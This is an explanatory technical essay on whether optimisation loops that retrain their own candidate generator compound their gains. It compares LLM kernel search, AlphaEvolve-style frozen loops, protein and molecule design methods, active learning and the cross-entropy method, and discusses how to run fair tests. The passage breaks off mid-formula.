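# Whether search loops that retrain their own candidate generator compound their gains

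## What the loop is, and what it would mean for its gains to compound

Many computer systems search for good designs by trial and error. One component proposes candidate solutions, another scores them, and the system stores the results so that later proposals can start from the best earlier ones. Such systems have found faster computer code, denser packings of circles in a square and new mathematical constructions. After scoring a batch of candidates, some of them also retrain the model that proposed it and use the retrained model in the next round. The idea is older than language models, but since 2025 several research groups have applied it to them. It bears on how fast AI might improve, because if every round improves the model, the gains of one round might enlarge the gains of the next. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it is easy to get wrong because almost any search appears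 to improve for as long as it runs.

### One case: a language model that writes GPU code

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) had a language model write kernels for TriMul, a matrix operation at the core of the protein-folding system AlphaFold. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and modify. Human programmers had already competed to write the fastest TriMul kernel, so there was a record to beat.

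In each round, the model wrote 512 kernels in eight groups of 64, and each group started from one kernel already in the store. A test program checked every kernel for correctness and timed it on an H100 processor. Faster kernels scored higher, and a kernel that failed the checks or ran out of time scored zero. The system added the kernels and their scores to the store. Then a training step changed the model so that it was more likely to write kernels like the high-scoring ones. After 50 rounds and 25,600 kernels, the best one ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The researchers estimated that a typical run cost around $500.

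They also sampled 25,600 kernels from the original model with no store and no training, and the best took 5,390 microseconds. The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the comparison run also lacked the store. A run with the store but no training would fall somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from these numbers.

A language model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, or weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on narrower material. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model on scores for its outputs instead of on example answers, making high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *Best-of-N sampling*, used in the 25,600-kernel comparison, draws N outputs independently from the same model and keeps the best, without any training. *Test-time training*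 updates a model's weights while it works on the problem to be solved, as in the kernel run.

### The loop in symbols

Write $\theta$ for the generator's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the candidate generator, a probability distribution over possible solutions. Let $d$ be the description of the problem, $R$ the evaluator, which turns a candidate into a score, and $H_t$ the archive, the store of candidates and scores at the start of round $t$. With one starting point per round, for simplicity, a round looks like this:

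$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{propose:}\quad & s_t \sim \text{select}(H_t), \qquad x_{t,i} \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid d, s_t), \quad i = 1,\dots,n\\
\text{evaluate:}\quad & r_{t,i} = R(x_{t,i})\\
\text{store:}\quad & H_{t+1} = H_t \cup \{(x_{t,i}, r_{t,i})\}\\
\text{update:}\quad & \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, H_{t+1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The update rule $U$ varies a good deal between systems. In the kernel run, it took one training step per round, from the current weights, on the newest batch. *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) updates the generator only once every several rounds, each time retraining the original model on good programs from the whole search so far. In that design, the weights carry nothing over from one update to the next except through the archive of programs, which accumulates during the search.

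With a frozen generator, the last line becomes $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$ and the other three stay the same. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the two Google DeepMind systems that made this kind of search well known, both use frozen generators.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch as a "pre-trained (frozen)" language model paired with an evaluator. The system keeps a database of working programs. It usually puts two of them in the prompt, sorted by score, and the model writes a new version. The database is divided into separate subpopulations, or islands. Periodically, the system wipes the weaker half of the islands and restarts them with copies of good programs from the others. With about a million samples and no fine-tuning on the problems, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions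 with no three on a line, larger than any such set then known.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a loop of six operations: sample a parent program and some others for inspiration, build a prompt, generate an edit, apply it, run the evaluator, and add the result to the database. None of these operations changes the weights of the Gemini models that write the edits. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) likewise states that AlphaEvolve "does not update the underlying model at all." The instructions in the prompt can also evolve, in a separate database, but this leaves the models unchanged too.

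A search loop can write good kernels with a frozen generator. AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini's own training by 23%, which Google DeepMind (2025) says cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, another standard kernel, by up to 32.5%. Google has offered the system to all its cloud customers since July 2026. Customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has used the system to write kernels on its Frontier supercomputer (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

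*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) treats the systems that train during the search as variants of this same loop, and the notation supports this, since the frozen and updated versions differ by one line. The frozen loop can also build on earlier success, because the generator's proposals depend on $s_t$ as well as on $\theta$. As the archive fills with better programs, the starting points improve, and so do the proposals from an unchanged model. An updated loop therefore has to beat the frozen loop, not just a model that starts from nothing every time.

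### Advantage, compounding and acceleration

Enthusiasm about these loops often slides between claims of quite different strength.

*Advantage* is the amount by which an updated loop beats a frozen one with the same budget. It is measured at one budget and can shrink as the budget grows. For example, if both loops eventually find the best possible circle packing, the updated loop no longer has an advantage, even if it got there sooner.

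*Compounding* is an advantage that grows over rounds because earlier updates make later rounds more productive. This could happen because the candidates that train the generator in round $t$ come from the generator that round $t-1$ produced. Better proposals could then make better training material, which would lead to better proposals, even if the update rule $U$ stays the same.

*Acceleration* is stronger still. It means that improvement per unit of cost rises from round to round, so it compares the loop with its own earlier rounds rather than with the frozen loop.

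A toy model separates the claims. It is only an illustration, with round numbers and no data behind them. Suppose the first round improves the best score by $g_1$. Easy improvements run out, so let rising difficulty multiply the expected gain by $(1-d)$ from each round to the next. Let each generator update multiply it by $(1+a)$. The gain in round $t$ is then

$$g_t = g_1\,\big[(1+a)(1-d)\big]^{t-1}.$$

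If the bracketed expression, $q$, is below one, the gains of an endless run add up to $g_1/(1-q)$. With $d = 0.3$ and no updates, $q$ is 0.7 and the frozen loop's gains total 3.33 times its first gain. Updates with $a = 0.2$ raise $q$ to 0.84 and the total to 6.25 times the first gain. That loop compounds, although each round gains less than the one before. The gains grow from round to round only if $q$ is above one, as with $a = 0.5$, where $q$ is 1.05.

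| Total gain after | Frozen ($a=0$, $q=0.70$) | $a=0.2$, $q=0.84$ | $a=0.5$, $q=1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 rounds | 2.77 | 3.64 | 5.53 |
| 10 rounds | 3.24 | 5.16 | 12.58 |
| 20 rounds | 3.33 | 6.06 | 33.07 |
| no end | 3.33 | 6.25 | no limit |

Gains accelerate when $(1+a)(1-d) > 1$, or equivalently $a > d/(1-d)$. At $d = 0.3$, every update has to raise the generator's productivity by more than about 43%. If difficulty halves the gain each round ($d = 0.5$), every update has to more than double the generator's productivity.

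The middle column shows how a short experiment can mislead. The gap between the $a=0.2$ loop and the frozen loop widens by 0.14 in round two, 0.22 in round three, 0.25 in round four and 0.26 in round five, then by less each round. An experimenter who stopped at round five would see the gap widening faster every round, even though the $a=0.2$ loop's own gains had been falling from the start.

A widening gap between the two loops' totals is also only weak evidence that updates build on one another. A single update before the first round that made every round 20% more productive would widen the gap too, because 20% of a growing total is a growing number. Strictly speaking, that is compounding, since an earlier update makes later rounds more productive, but no update builds on another. The ratio of the two loops' gains in the same round is a better measure. In the toy model with $a = 0.2$, it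 rises from 1 to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, whereas after a single update it would stay at 1.2.

The toy model probably overstates the benefit of updating. It ties difficulty to the number of rounds, so both loops face the same difficulty in round ten. In practice, difficulty depends more on how good the best candidate already is, and by round ten the updated loop has the better candidate, which is harder to improve on. There is also no reason to expect $a$ to stay constant for long.

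Other papers draw similar distinctions under different names. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps produce a successor that achieves a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources. On a plain reading this is close to acceleration, and the $a=0.2$ loop would fail the test. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a system that acts better from a better procedure for training one, and compares procedures by running each from the same untrained starting point. This matters here because a retrained generator may write better kernels without learning any faster from the next batch. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey by Wen and colleagues, concludes that existing studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

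### Why a rising best score proves nothing

Reports on these systems usually include a chart of the best score so far, and the line always goes up. It can't do anything else. The quantity on the chart is

$$M(t) = \max_{1 \le s \le t} R(x_s),$$

the highest score among the first $t$ candidates, and a maximum over a growing set never falls. (The formula assumes that higher is better. For runtimes the line goes down, for the same reason.)

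The best score so far can't fall, and it can keep rising even if the generator learns nothing. Suppose a generator never changes and produces scores at random from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected best of $N$ draws is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, which is 2.9 for ten draws, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3, without limit. Someone who saw only the best score might well conclude that the generator was getting better.

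Charts of the whole batch are more informative. Yuksekgonul and colleagues show one for the kernel run, in which the distribution of scores moves towards faster kernels between the first round and the last. That rules out luck in the maximum as the only explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the update. A frozen generator with a good archive would also produce better batches later on, because it would start from better kernels.

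### What a fair test needs

The obvious remedy is to run a frozen loop alongside and compare, but the hard part is making the two runs equal. The usual standard is an equal number of samples, which isn't enough because training also uses compute. Surina and colleagues say that their method's gains require extra compute in the training phase. If training doubles the compute used per round in the toy model, the frozen loop gets two rounds for every one of the updated loop's. With $a = 0.2$, the updated loop is then behind after two of its own rounds (1.84 against 2.53), level after four, and ahead only from the fifth. A comparison by samples would have put it ahead from round two.

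The prompts have to match as well. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran an open evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, on a circle-packing problem, changing only the prompt. It reached the known bound in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three with minimal hints. They then gave every method the same prompts and the same $20 budget on nine mathematical problems. Random sampling from the model matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and a simple method that shows the model a random subset of its earlier working programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve got only one run per problem, so the ranking is rough, but the results show that simple baselines can be strong.

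Limits on output length can also unintentionally bias a comparison against the frozen model. In the same project as the kernel run, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve that keeps its model frozen, with the same number of samples. They cautioned that its long prompts caused many answers to be cut off. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, measured the same kind of bias between a reasoning model and a version of it with further reinforcement learning. A limit of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) cut off 30.6% of the original model's answers and 12.2% of the further-trained model's.

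Luck can also decide which search strategy looks best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary strategies that use the same language model, over forty seeds of 200 iterations each, where a *seed* is one independent run of the whole search from its own random start. On a task about cutting the cost of broadcasting data between clouds, the strategy that came last with one seed came first when each strategy could keep the best of forty. The best result of $k$ runs rises with $k$ even if the method stays the same, so a team that reports its best run out of many has an advantage over a baseline that ran once. None of the three strategies trained the model. If rankings are that unstable when only the search rules differ, comparing a single run of an updated loop with a single run of a frozen one provides very little evidence about which is better.

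Oved and colleagues found that rankings also shift with the size of the budget. One reason to check retrained generators at several budgets is that training can improve their results with one attempt but worsen them with hundreds. Researchers who train models on mathematics problems measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

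Researchers still disagree about how general this reversal is. Yang re-examined nine public models at the usual length limits and found that only one narrowly met a proper statistical standard for a reversal, and even that one failed after correction for testing several models. But in Yang's controlled runs, four models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base fell behind it at around 200 attempts per problem and stayed behind up to 4,096. A fifth, which Yang fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, stayed ahead of the base throughout. These are right-or-wrong problems with independent attempts and no archive, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a search for faster kernels. Still, a search that draws 25,600 candidates is at the high end of the range of attempts, where a lead at one attempt matters least. Surina and colleagues give better evidence than most, reporting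 ten seeds at 9,600, 16,000 and 22,400 programs, with a gap that widens in most cases.

Even a fair comparison of the two loops can't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of the archive. By the later rounds, the loops have different archives as well as different weights, and an early lucky find can keep helping through the archive alone. A clearer test is to freeze a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the trained weights, and run it against the original model from the same starting archive with the same budget. Wang and colleagues did this with ThetaEvolve, which trains a small open model during the search. They used three seeds for their main runs, and they left out a training aid that would have made the sample counts unequal between the trained and untrained runs. In the checkpoint test, the search improved faster with the trained checkpoint than with the original model.

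One swap of that kind shows that the weights hold something useful. It can't show compounding, because a single good update early in the run would produce the same result. To test for compounding, an experimenter would need to save checkpoints, say after rounds 5, 10 and 20, freeze each one, and start them all from the same archive. If each later checkpoint gets further than the one before on the same budget, the updates are building on one another. If the checkpoint from round 20 does no better than the one from round 5, any gains between those rounds came from the archive or from more sampling.

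## How the loop differs from active learning

Loops that retrain their generator are easy to confuse with two older methods, active learning and Bayesian optimisation, because all three use earlier results to decide what to test next, train a model on the outcome and repeat. But the older methods train a *predictor*, a model that estimates a candidate's score without running the evaluator, while these loops train the generator. The TriMul kernel run, for example, trained its generator. It had no predictor because its test program could time every kernel directly.

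Predictors are useful where evaluation is slow or expensive, such as when a laboratory has to make and measure a protein. A better predictor wastes fewer tests on poor candidates, but it can only choose among candidates that have already been proposed.

### Active learning chooses what to label

In *pool-based* active learning, the candidates already exist. A hospital might have 100,000 scans and enough money for a specialist to label 500 of them. The procedure is roughly this:

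1. The specialist labels a small random sample, and the computer trains a predictor on it.
2. The computer applies the predictor to the rest of the pool.
3. It picks the scans whose labels should improve the predictor most, often those where the predictor is least certain.
4. The specialist labels them, the computer retrains the predictor, and the cycle repeats until the money runs out.

The end product is an accurate predictor. The pool stays as it was, and nobody is looking for the best scan.

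The standard example of how many labels active learning can save is finding a threshold on a line. Every item is a number, and its label is negative below some unknown threshold and positive above it. The goal is to mislabel no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new items. If the labels go to random items, the threshold could be anywhere between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive, and shrinking that gap to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Active learning can use binary search instead. If the middle item is positive, everything to its right must be positive too, so those items don't need labeling. Each further label halves the stretch that could contain the threshold. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that $\log_2(m)+1$ labels chosen this way can replace $m$ labels on random items, so 11 labels are enough for 1,024 items. The number of labels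 needed falls from order $1/\varepsilon$ to order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Binary search shows something like compounding without any generator. After $n$ labels, the error is roughly proportional to $1/n$ with random labelling and to $2^{-n}$ with binary search. The ratio between these errors keeps growing because each answer makes the next question more informative. Evidence that a loop builds on its earlier rounds therefore does not by itself show that generator updates are responsible.

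The large saving depends on rather special conditions, including reliable labels. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that binary search works badly with even a little noise. A single wrong label can send the search into the wrong half of the line. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed when even the best available predictor errs on a fraction $\eta$ of items and the aim is to get within $\varepsilon$ of its error rate. For predictors of a given complexity, active learning needs at least order $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, compared with order $\eta/\varepsilon^2$ for random labelling. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the two bounds differ by a factor of ten however small $\varepsilon$ becomes, whereas the saving in the noise-free threshold problem grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

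*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves a similar limit for decision stumps, which classify items by a threshold on a single feature, much like a threshold on the line. Finding a stump whose error is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the best possible takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, even if the algorithm chooses every item to be labelled. The proof compares labelling to tossing a coin to find out whether heads is more likely than tails, which takes many tosses if the coin is nearly fair.

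Rare classes can also remove the saving in labels, even when every label is correct. Suppose the positive items fill a short interval on the line. Binary search can't start without a positive item, and finding one takes about a thousand random labels if only one item in a thousand is positive. In two or more dimensions, according to *Active Learning*, order $1/\varepsilon$ labels are unavoidable in the worst case.

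*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that, with noise-free labels, active learning needs a vanishing share of the labels that random labelling needs, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, if and only if the *star number* is finite. The star number is the size of the largest set of items for which some allowed labelling stays allowed when any single label is flipped. It is two for thresholds. For intervals it is infinite, because a tiny interval can single out any item on the line.

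Active learning can save many labels even in high dimensions if the data are well behaved. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) considers flat boundaries through the origin in $D$ dimensions, with data in a single-peaked cloud. The lower bound on the number of labels needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ is of order $D/\varepsilon$ for random labelling and $D\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for active learning.

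### Bayesian optimisation looks for the best candidate

Someone who wants the brightest possible protein doesn't need a predictor that is accurate for dim ones. Bayesian optimisation trains a predictor only as a means of finding a maximum. For every candidate $x$, the predictor gives an expected score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. An *acquisition function* combines them into one number that says how worthwhile a measurement would be. A common choice is the upper confidence bound,

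$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x).$$

The optimiser measures the candidate with the highest $a(x)$, adds the result to its data, refits the predictor and repeats. With $\kappa = 0$, it always measures the candidate with the highest prediction. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* describes this greedy rule as the simplest option and says laboratories use it widely. With a larger $\kappa$, the optimiser measures more unfamiliar candidates, which may improve its predictions and help it find better candidates later. With only the $\sigma$ term, the rule would be a form of active learning.

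In active learning, the candidates usually come from a fixed list, a fixed rule for making mutations or a generative model trained beforehand. Regenwetter, Picard and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction for engineering design in *Generative Optimization*. In surrogate-assisted optimisation, a predictor replaces the expensive test and the search procedure stays the same. Other methods build a generative model into the search procedure, and some retrain that model during the search.

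A search loop can use new data without retraining its generator. Amin et al. (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization of Antibodies Informed by a Generative Model of Evolving Sequences*, trained a language model on hundreds of thousands of families of related antibodies. They then kept the model fixed and used a sampling procedure to steer its designs towards sequences that fit the measurements so far. In simulations this was substantially more efficient than earlier methods, and in the laboratory it produced stronger and more stable binders.

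### One design problem, three methods

Suppose a laboratory wants a brighter fluorescent protein and can measure 100 variants a week.

| | Active learning | Bayesian optimisation | Loop with generator updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An accurate predictor of brightness | The brightest protein | The brightest protein |
| Model that changes | Predictor | Predictor | Generator, and sometimes a predictor too |
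| Weekly choice | Which existing variants to measure, often the least certain | Which candidates to measure, weighing predicted brightness and uncertainty | Which new variants to create |
| Source of training data | Measurements of items from a fixed pool | Measurements of promising candidates from a fixed source | Scores of the generator's own earlier proposals |

If a fixed pool doesn't contain the brightest protein, no amount of measuring will find it. A generator that covers every sequence can propose that protein, but may give it so little probability that the laboratory would never see it. Updating the generator can make the protein likely enough to turn up. However, a predictor trained on earlier proteins may be less accurate on the new ones.

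### Why moving the generator makes predictions less reliable

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this problem *feedback covariate shift*. *Covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the relationship between an input and its score stays the same. The word "feedback" adds that the new inputs depend on the old data. Write $Z$ for the training data, $n$ pairs of a protein $X_i$ and its measured brightness $Y_i$. The process is then

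$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{training:}\quad & X_i \sim P_X, \qquad Y_i \sim P_{Y\mid X_i}, \quad i=1,\dots,n\\
\text{design:}\quad & X_{\text{new}} \sim \tilde P_{X;Z}, \qquad Y_{\text{new}} \sim P_{Y\mid X_{\text{new}}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The rule $P_{Y\mid X}$ that links sequence to brightness is a fact of nature, so it is the same for the training proteins and the proteins the search proposes. The distribution of proteins is different, and the training data determine the new one. A predictor's error on the training proteins is therefore a poor guide to its error on the proposed ones. Selection makes this worse, because a search for high predictions tends to find proteins whose brightness the predictor overestimates, as well as proteins that really are bright.

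Fannjiang and colleagues point out that active learning and Bayesian optimisation also produce this shift. When candidates come from a fixed pool, however, the shift cannot extend beyond the pool, whereas a loop that updates its generator starts each round from the previous round's proposals.

To measure the effect, they used a dataset of the brightness of all 8,192 combinations of two parent proteins at thirteen positions. They trained a simple linear predictor on 96, 192 or 384 random variants and then drew new designs with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\mu(x)}$, where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted brightness. At $\lambda = 0$ the designs are random, and higher values concentrate them on proteins with high predictions. For each design, they computed an interval that, after accounting for the shift, should contain the true brightness at least 90% of the time. With $\lambda = 6$ and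 up to 192 training variants, many of these intervals spanned the dataset's whole range of brightness, so the predictions were close to useless.

Whether a bolder search helps depends on the problem. For blue fluorescence, designs continued to benefit up to $\lambda = 6$. For red fluorescence, the average prediction also kept rising, but beyond $\lambda = 2$ fewer designs had an interval entirely above the brightness of a known parent protein.

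More data don't necessarily solve the problem. In a second experiment, on proteins from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, the predictor learned from about 7.5 million sequences, but at the highest setting, $\lambda = 7$, more than 17% of the designs still had intervals of infinite size. Both experiments cover only one step of design. In a longer loop, the training data would include earlier designs, so they would no longer be the independent random sample that the 90% guarantee assumes.

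### What each kind of update contributes

Several methods published between 2018 and 2020 retrain the generator, the predictor or both. Comparing them helps show where the gains come from.

Brookes and Listgarten (2018), in *Design by adaptive sampling*, update the generator and leave the predictor fixed. Let $P_\beta(y \ge \gamma_t \mid x)$ be the probability, according to a predictor with parameters $\beta$, that candidate $x$ scores at least $\gamma_t$. In each round the method draws $M$ candidates from the current generator and computes

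$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} P_\beta(y \ge \gamma_t \mid x_{t,i})\,\log \pi_\theta(x_{t,i}).$$

The new generator gives more probability to candidates that are likely to pass the threshold. The threshold rises as the generator improves. If the threshold started at its final level, almost no candidate would pass and the generator would have nothing to learn from. With a noise-free predictor, every weight is zero or one, and the rule closely resembles the older cross-entropy method.

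Brookes and Listgarten tested this on DNA sequences of 6 to 13 letters, short enough to score every possible sequence and identify the best. With 10,000 samples, their method nearly always found it. A method that searches through a frozen generator struggled to beat random sampling, as did one that retrains its generator but keeps its threshold fixed and replaces only the oldest part of its training set each time. Retraining alone therefore can't explain the gain, and how the method selects and weights its training examples matters at least as much.

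The test also treated the predictor as correct by definition. The loop makes no new measurements, so it can't add any information about DNA that the predictor lacks. It only shifts the generator toward sequences with high predictions, which helps only if those predictions are right.

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, deal with a fallible predictor by tying the generator to its starting point. They multiply each candidate's weight by a ratio of two probabilities, so that the weight becomes

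$$\frac{\pi_{\theta_0}(x_{t,i})}{\pi_{\theta_t}(x_{t,i})}\;P_\beta(y \ge \gamma_t \mid x_{t,i}).$$

The numerator of each candidate's weight is its probability under the original generator, which was trained on the same kind of sequences as the predictor. A candidate that would have been very unlikely at the start therefore gets little weight, however high its prediction. The test used predictors trained on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth of a fluorescence dataset, and a separate model simulated the true brightness. The version tied to the original generator reached the highest true brightness, while the untied method from 2018 moved into regions where the predictions were high and wrong. Every method was allowed 10,000 sequences, so the failure wasn't due to a shortage of samples.

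Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the predictor as well, without any new measurements. As the generator moves, they give more weight to the old measurements that most resemble its current proposals:

$$\beta_t = \arg\max_\beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\pi_{\theta_t}(x_j)}{p_0(x_j)}\right)^{\alpha} \log p_\beta(y_j \mid x_j).$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of the original training data. With $\alpha = 0$, all measurements count equally, and with $\alpha = 1$, the correction for the shift is complete. A complete correction makes the predictor unstable if the generator has moved far from $p_0$, because a handful of measurements then carry nearly all the weight. The main experiment used $\alpha = 0.2$.

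That experiment was a simulated search for materials that superconduct at high temperatures. It compared six design methods, each with and without retraining of the predictor. In all six, retraining raised the median true critical temperature of the designs that the predictor ranked highest, by between 8.1 and 32.6 kelvin averaged over ten trials. For conditioning by adaptive sampling, the median rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the chance that a top design beat everything in the training data rose from 0.11% to 3.78%. Both versions had the same measurements, so extra data can't explain the difference. The generator also learned in both versions, so the gain came from retraining the predictor rather than the generator.

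Reward-weighted regression, one of the six methods, also shows that an accurate predictor and a good design are different goals. When its predictor was retrained, the correlation between predicted and true temperatures fell from 0.92 to 0.65 and the typical error grew from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvin, so the retrained predictor looks worse by the standards of active learning. Yet the median design improved from 43.4 to 71.4 kelvin. Accuracy probably fell because the search had moved to better materials, where prediction is harder.

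*Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) reports the best test of generator updates in this group. It combines Bayesian optimisation with a generative model that turns a short list of numbers, a point in its *latent space*, into a molecule. The optimiser searches that space for points that produce good molecules. If the generator stays frozen, most points in the usable part of the space produce molecules like those it was trained on, most of them mediocre. Even a perfect optimiser may then fail to find anything much better, because the space may not contain it.

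Their remedy is to retrain the generator periodically on all the molecules so far, including the new ones, with more weight on the better ones. If $N$ is the number of molecules and the best has rank zero, the weights are

$$w(x) \propto \frac{1}{kN + \operatorname{rank}(x)},$$

and the generator minimises its usual training loss with each molecule's contribution multiplied by $w(x)$. A small $k$ concentrates the weight at the top. With $k = 0.001$, the best 1% of the molecules receive about 35% of the weight. This lets a few discoveries change a large model. If 50 new molecules join a dataset of 250,000, they make up 0.02% of it, but if they are the 50 best, they receive about 2.6% of the weight.

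The task was to maximise a standard chemical score based on how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. Every version had 500 evaluations, and the retrained version updated its generator every 50. These are the median best scores over five runs:

| Version | Median best score |
|---|---|
| No weighting, frozen generator | 5.65 |
| Weighted training, no retraining during the search | 5.95 |
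| Weighted training and periodic retraining | 21.20 |

In all three versions, the predictor kept learning from the new evaluations, so the extra data did little without the generator updates. The version in the middle row used weighted training without later retraining, which amounts to a single generator update before the search. That update added 0.30 to the median, and almost all the gain came from retraining the generator on what the search had found.

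This is strong evidence that retraining has an advantage, but the task probably makes that advantage look larger than it would usually be. The highest-scoring molecules were all extremely large, and earlier work had found that larger molecules score higher. Once the generator had learned to make bigger molecules, it could keep raising scores by making them bigger still, and few useful design problems allow this.

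Tripp and colleagues call their method "capable of recursive self-improvement". Scores often jumped just after a retraining, and more frequent retraining generally helped, though not on a second task, fitting arithmetic expressions. These observations are consistent with compounding, but the researchers didn't compare successive checkpoints, and they say they lacked the computing power to study long runs.

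The cost of training is less of an objection here than in the kernel example. Tripp and colleagues note that training a model can cost very little compared with a single laboratory experiment, so methods that run the same number of experiments may have nearly the same budget. Regenwetter and colleagues are more cautious about engineering, and list the cost of repeated retraining as a significant concern, along with the risk of diversity collapse.

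Some newer systems use the same model as predictor and generator. Furui and Ohue (2025), in *ALLM-Ab*, fine-tune a protein language model to rank antibody variants and then sample new variants from it. They call the method active learning, but each update changes which variants the model proposes as well as how it ranks them. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to sample from an old copy of the model and use the new one only for ranking.

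### Antibodies in the laboratory

Laboratory programmes are a harder test than simulations because their measurements are real and expensive. *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning* describes a Genentech programme that combined generative models, property predictors and active-learning methods for choosing what to measure. The programme started with eleven antibodies from immunised animals, directed at four targets of medical interest. Over four rounds, researchers tested more than 1,800 variants and fed the measurements back into the system. For ten of the eleven antibodies, they found variants that bound 3 to 100 times better than the original.

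That range is for the programme as a whole, so it doesn't show whether later rounds gained more or less than earlier ones. Even a steady rise from round to round would be hard to interpret, because the maximum number of edits to the starting antibody increased from 6 in the first round to 8 in the second and 12 in the third. A later round could therefore do better because the models had improved, because there were more data, or because the designs could differ more from the starting antibody, and comparing the rounds can't isolate the effect of retraining.

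A single round can also produce large gains. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* trains a predictor on one round of about 100 to 200 measured variants and uses it to choose combinations of mutations. For one antibody, this improved binding 2.7-fold and increased the amount cells produced 6.5-fold. The starting points and targets differ too much for a direct comparison with Genentech's results. Still, a fair test of a four-round loop should include a version that makes the same total number of measurements in a single round.

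To isolate the effect of retraining the generator, a laboratory could run two versions of the loop side by side and retrain the generator in only one. Both versions would retrain their predictors on the pooled measurements from both and follow the same edit limits. Genentech's programme tested an average of about 40 variants per starting antibody per round, so each version would get about 20. That is few for any one antibody, but with eleven starting antibodies the laboratory could compare the two versions eleven times.

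## Classical search methods that refit their own sampling distribution

In the oldest loops with generator updates, the candidate generator is a probability distribution, such as a bell curve, with few enough parameters that mathematicians can prove what the updates do. The standard versions of these loops also discard each batch of candidates after the update instead of archiving it, so one round can help the next only through the generator's parameters. This makes the effect of the updates much easier to isolate.

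### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method to estimate the probabilities of rare events, such as the failure of a reliable network. Random sampling almost never produces such an event, so the method shifts the sampling distribution towards conditions that make it more common. Excellent solutions are similarly rare under random sampling, and in 1999 Rubinstein published a version of the method for optimisation.

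To maximise a score $R$, the user chooses a batch size $N$, an elite fraction $q$ such as 10%, a smoothing rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and starting parameters $\theta_0$. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw $N$ candidates $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from the generator $\pi_{\theta_t}$.
2. Score them all, and set the threshold $\gamma_t$ to the lowest score among the best $qN$, the elites.
3. Find the parameters that make the elites most probable:
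$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i:\,R(x_i)\ge\gamma_t} \log \pi_\theta(x_i).$$
4. Move the generator towards them: $\theta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t + \alpha\,\hat\theta$.
5. Stop if the distribution has narrowed to almost a single candidate. Otherwise start the next round.

Maximising the sum in step 3 is the same as minimising the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the elites and the generator. If the generator is a normal distribution, its new mean and variance are those of the elites.

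If the candidates are strings of bits, the generator can hold one probability $p_j$ for each bit, the chance that bit $j$ is a one. Researchers in evolutionary computation arrived at almost the same method from another direction. Their *estimation-of-distribution algorithms* evolve a probability distribution instead of a population. In one of them, population-based incremental learning, the update from the $k$ best candidates is

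$$p_j \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,p_j + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{(i),j},$$

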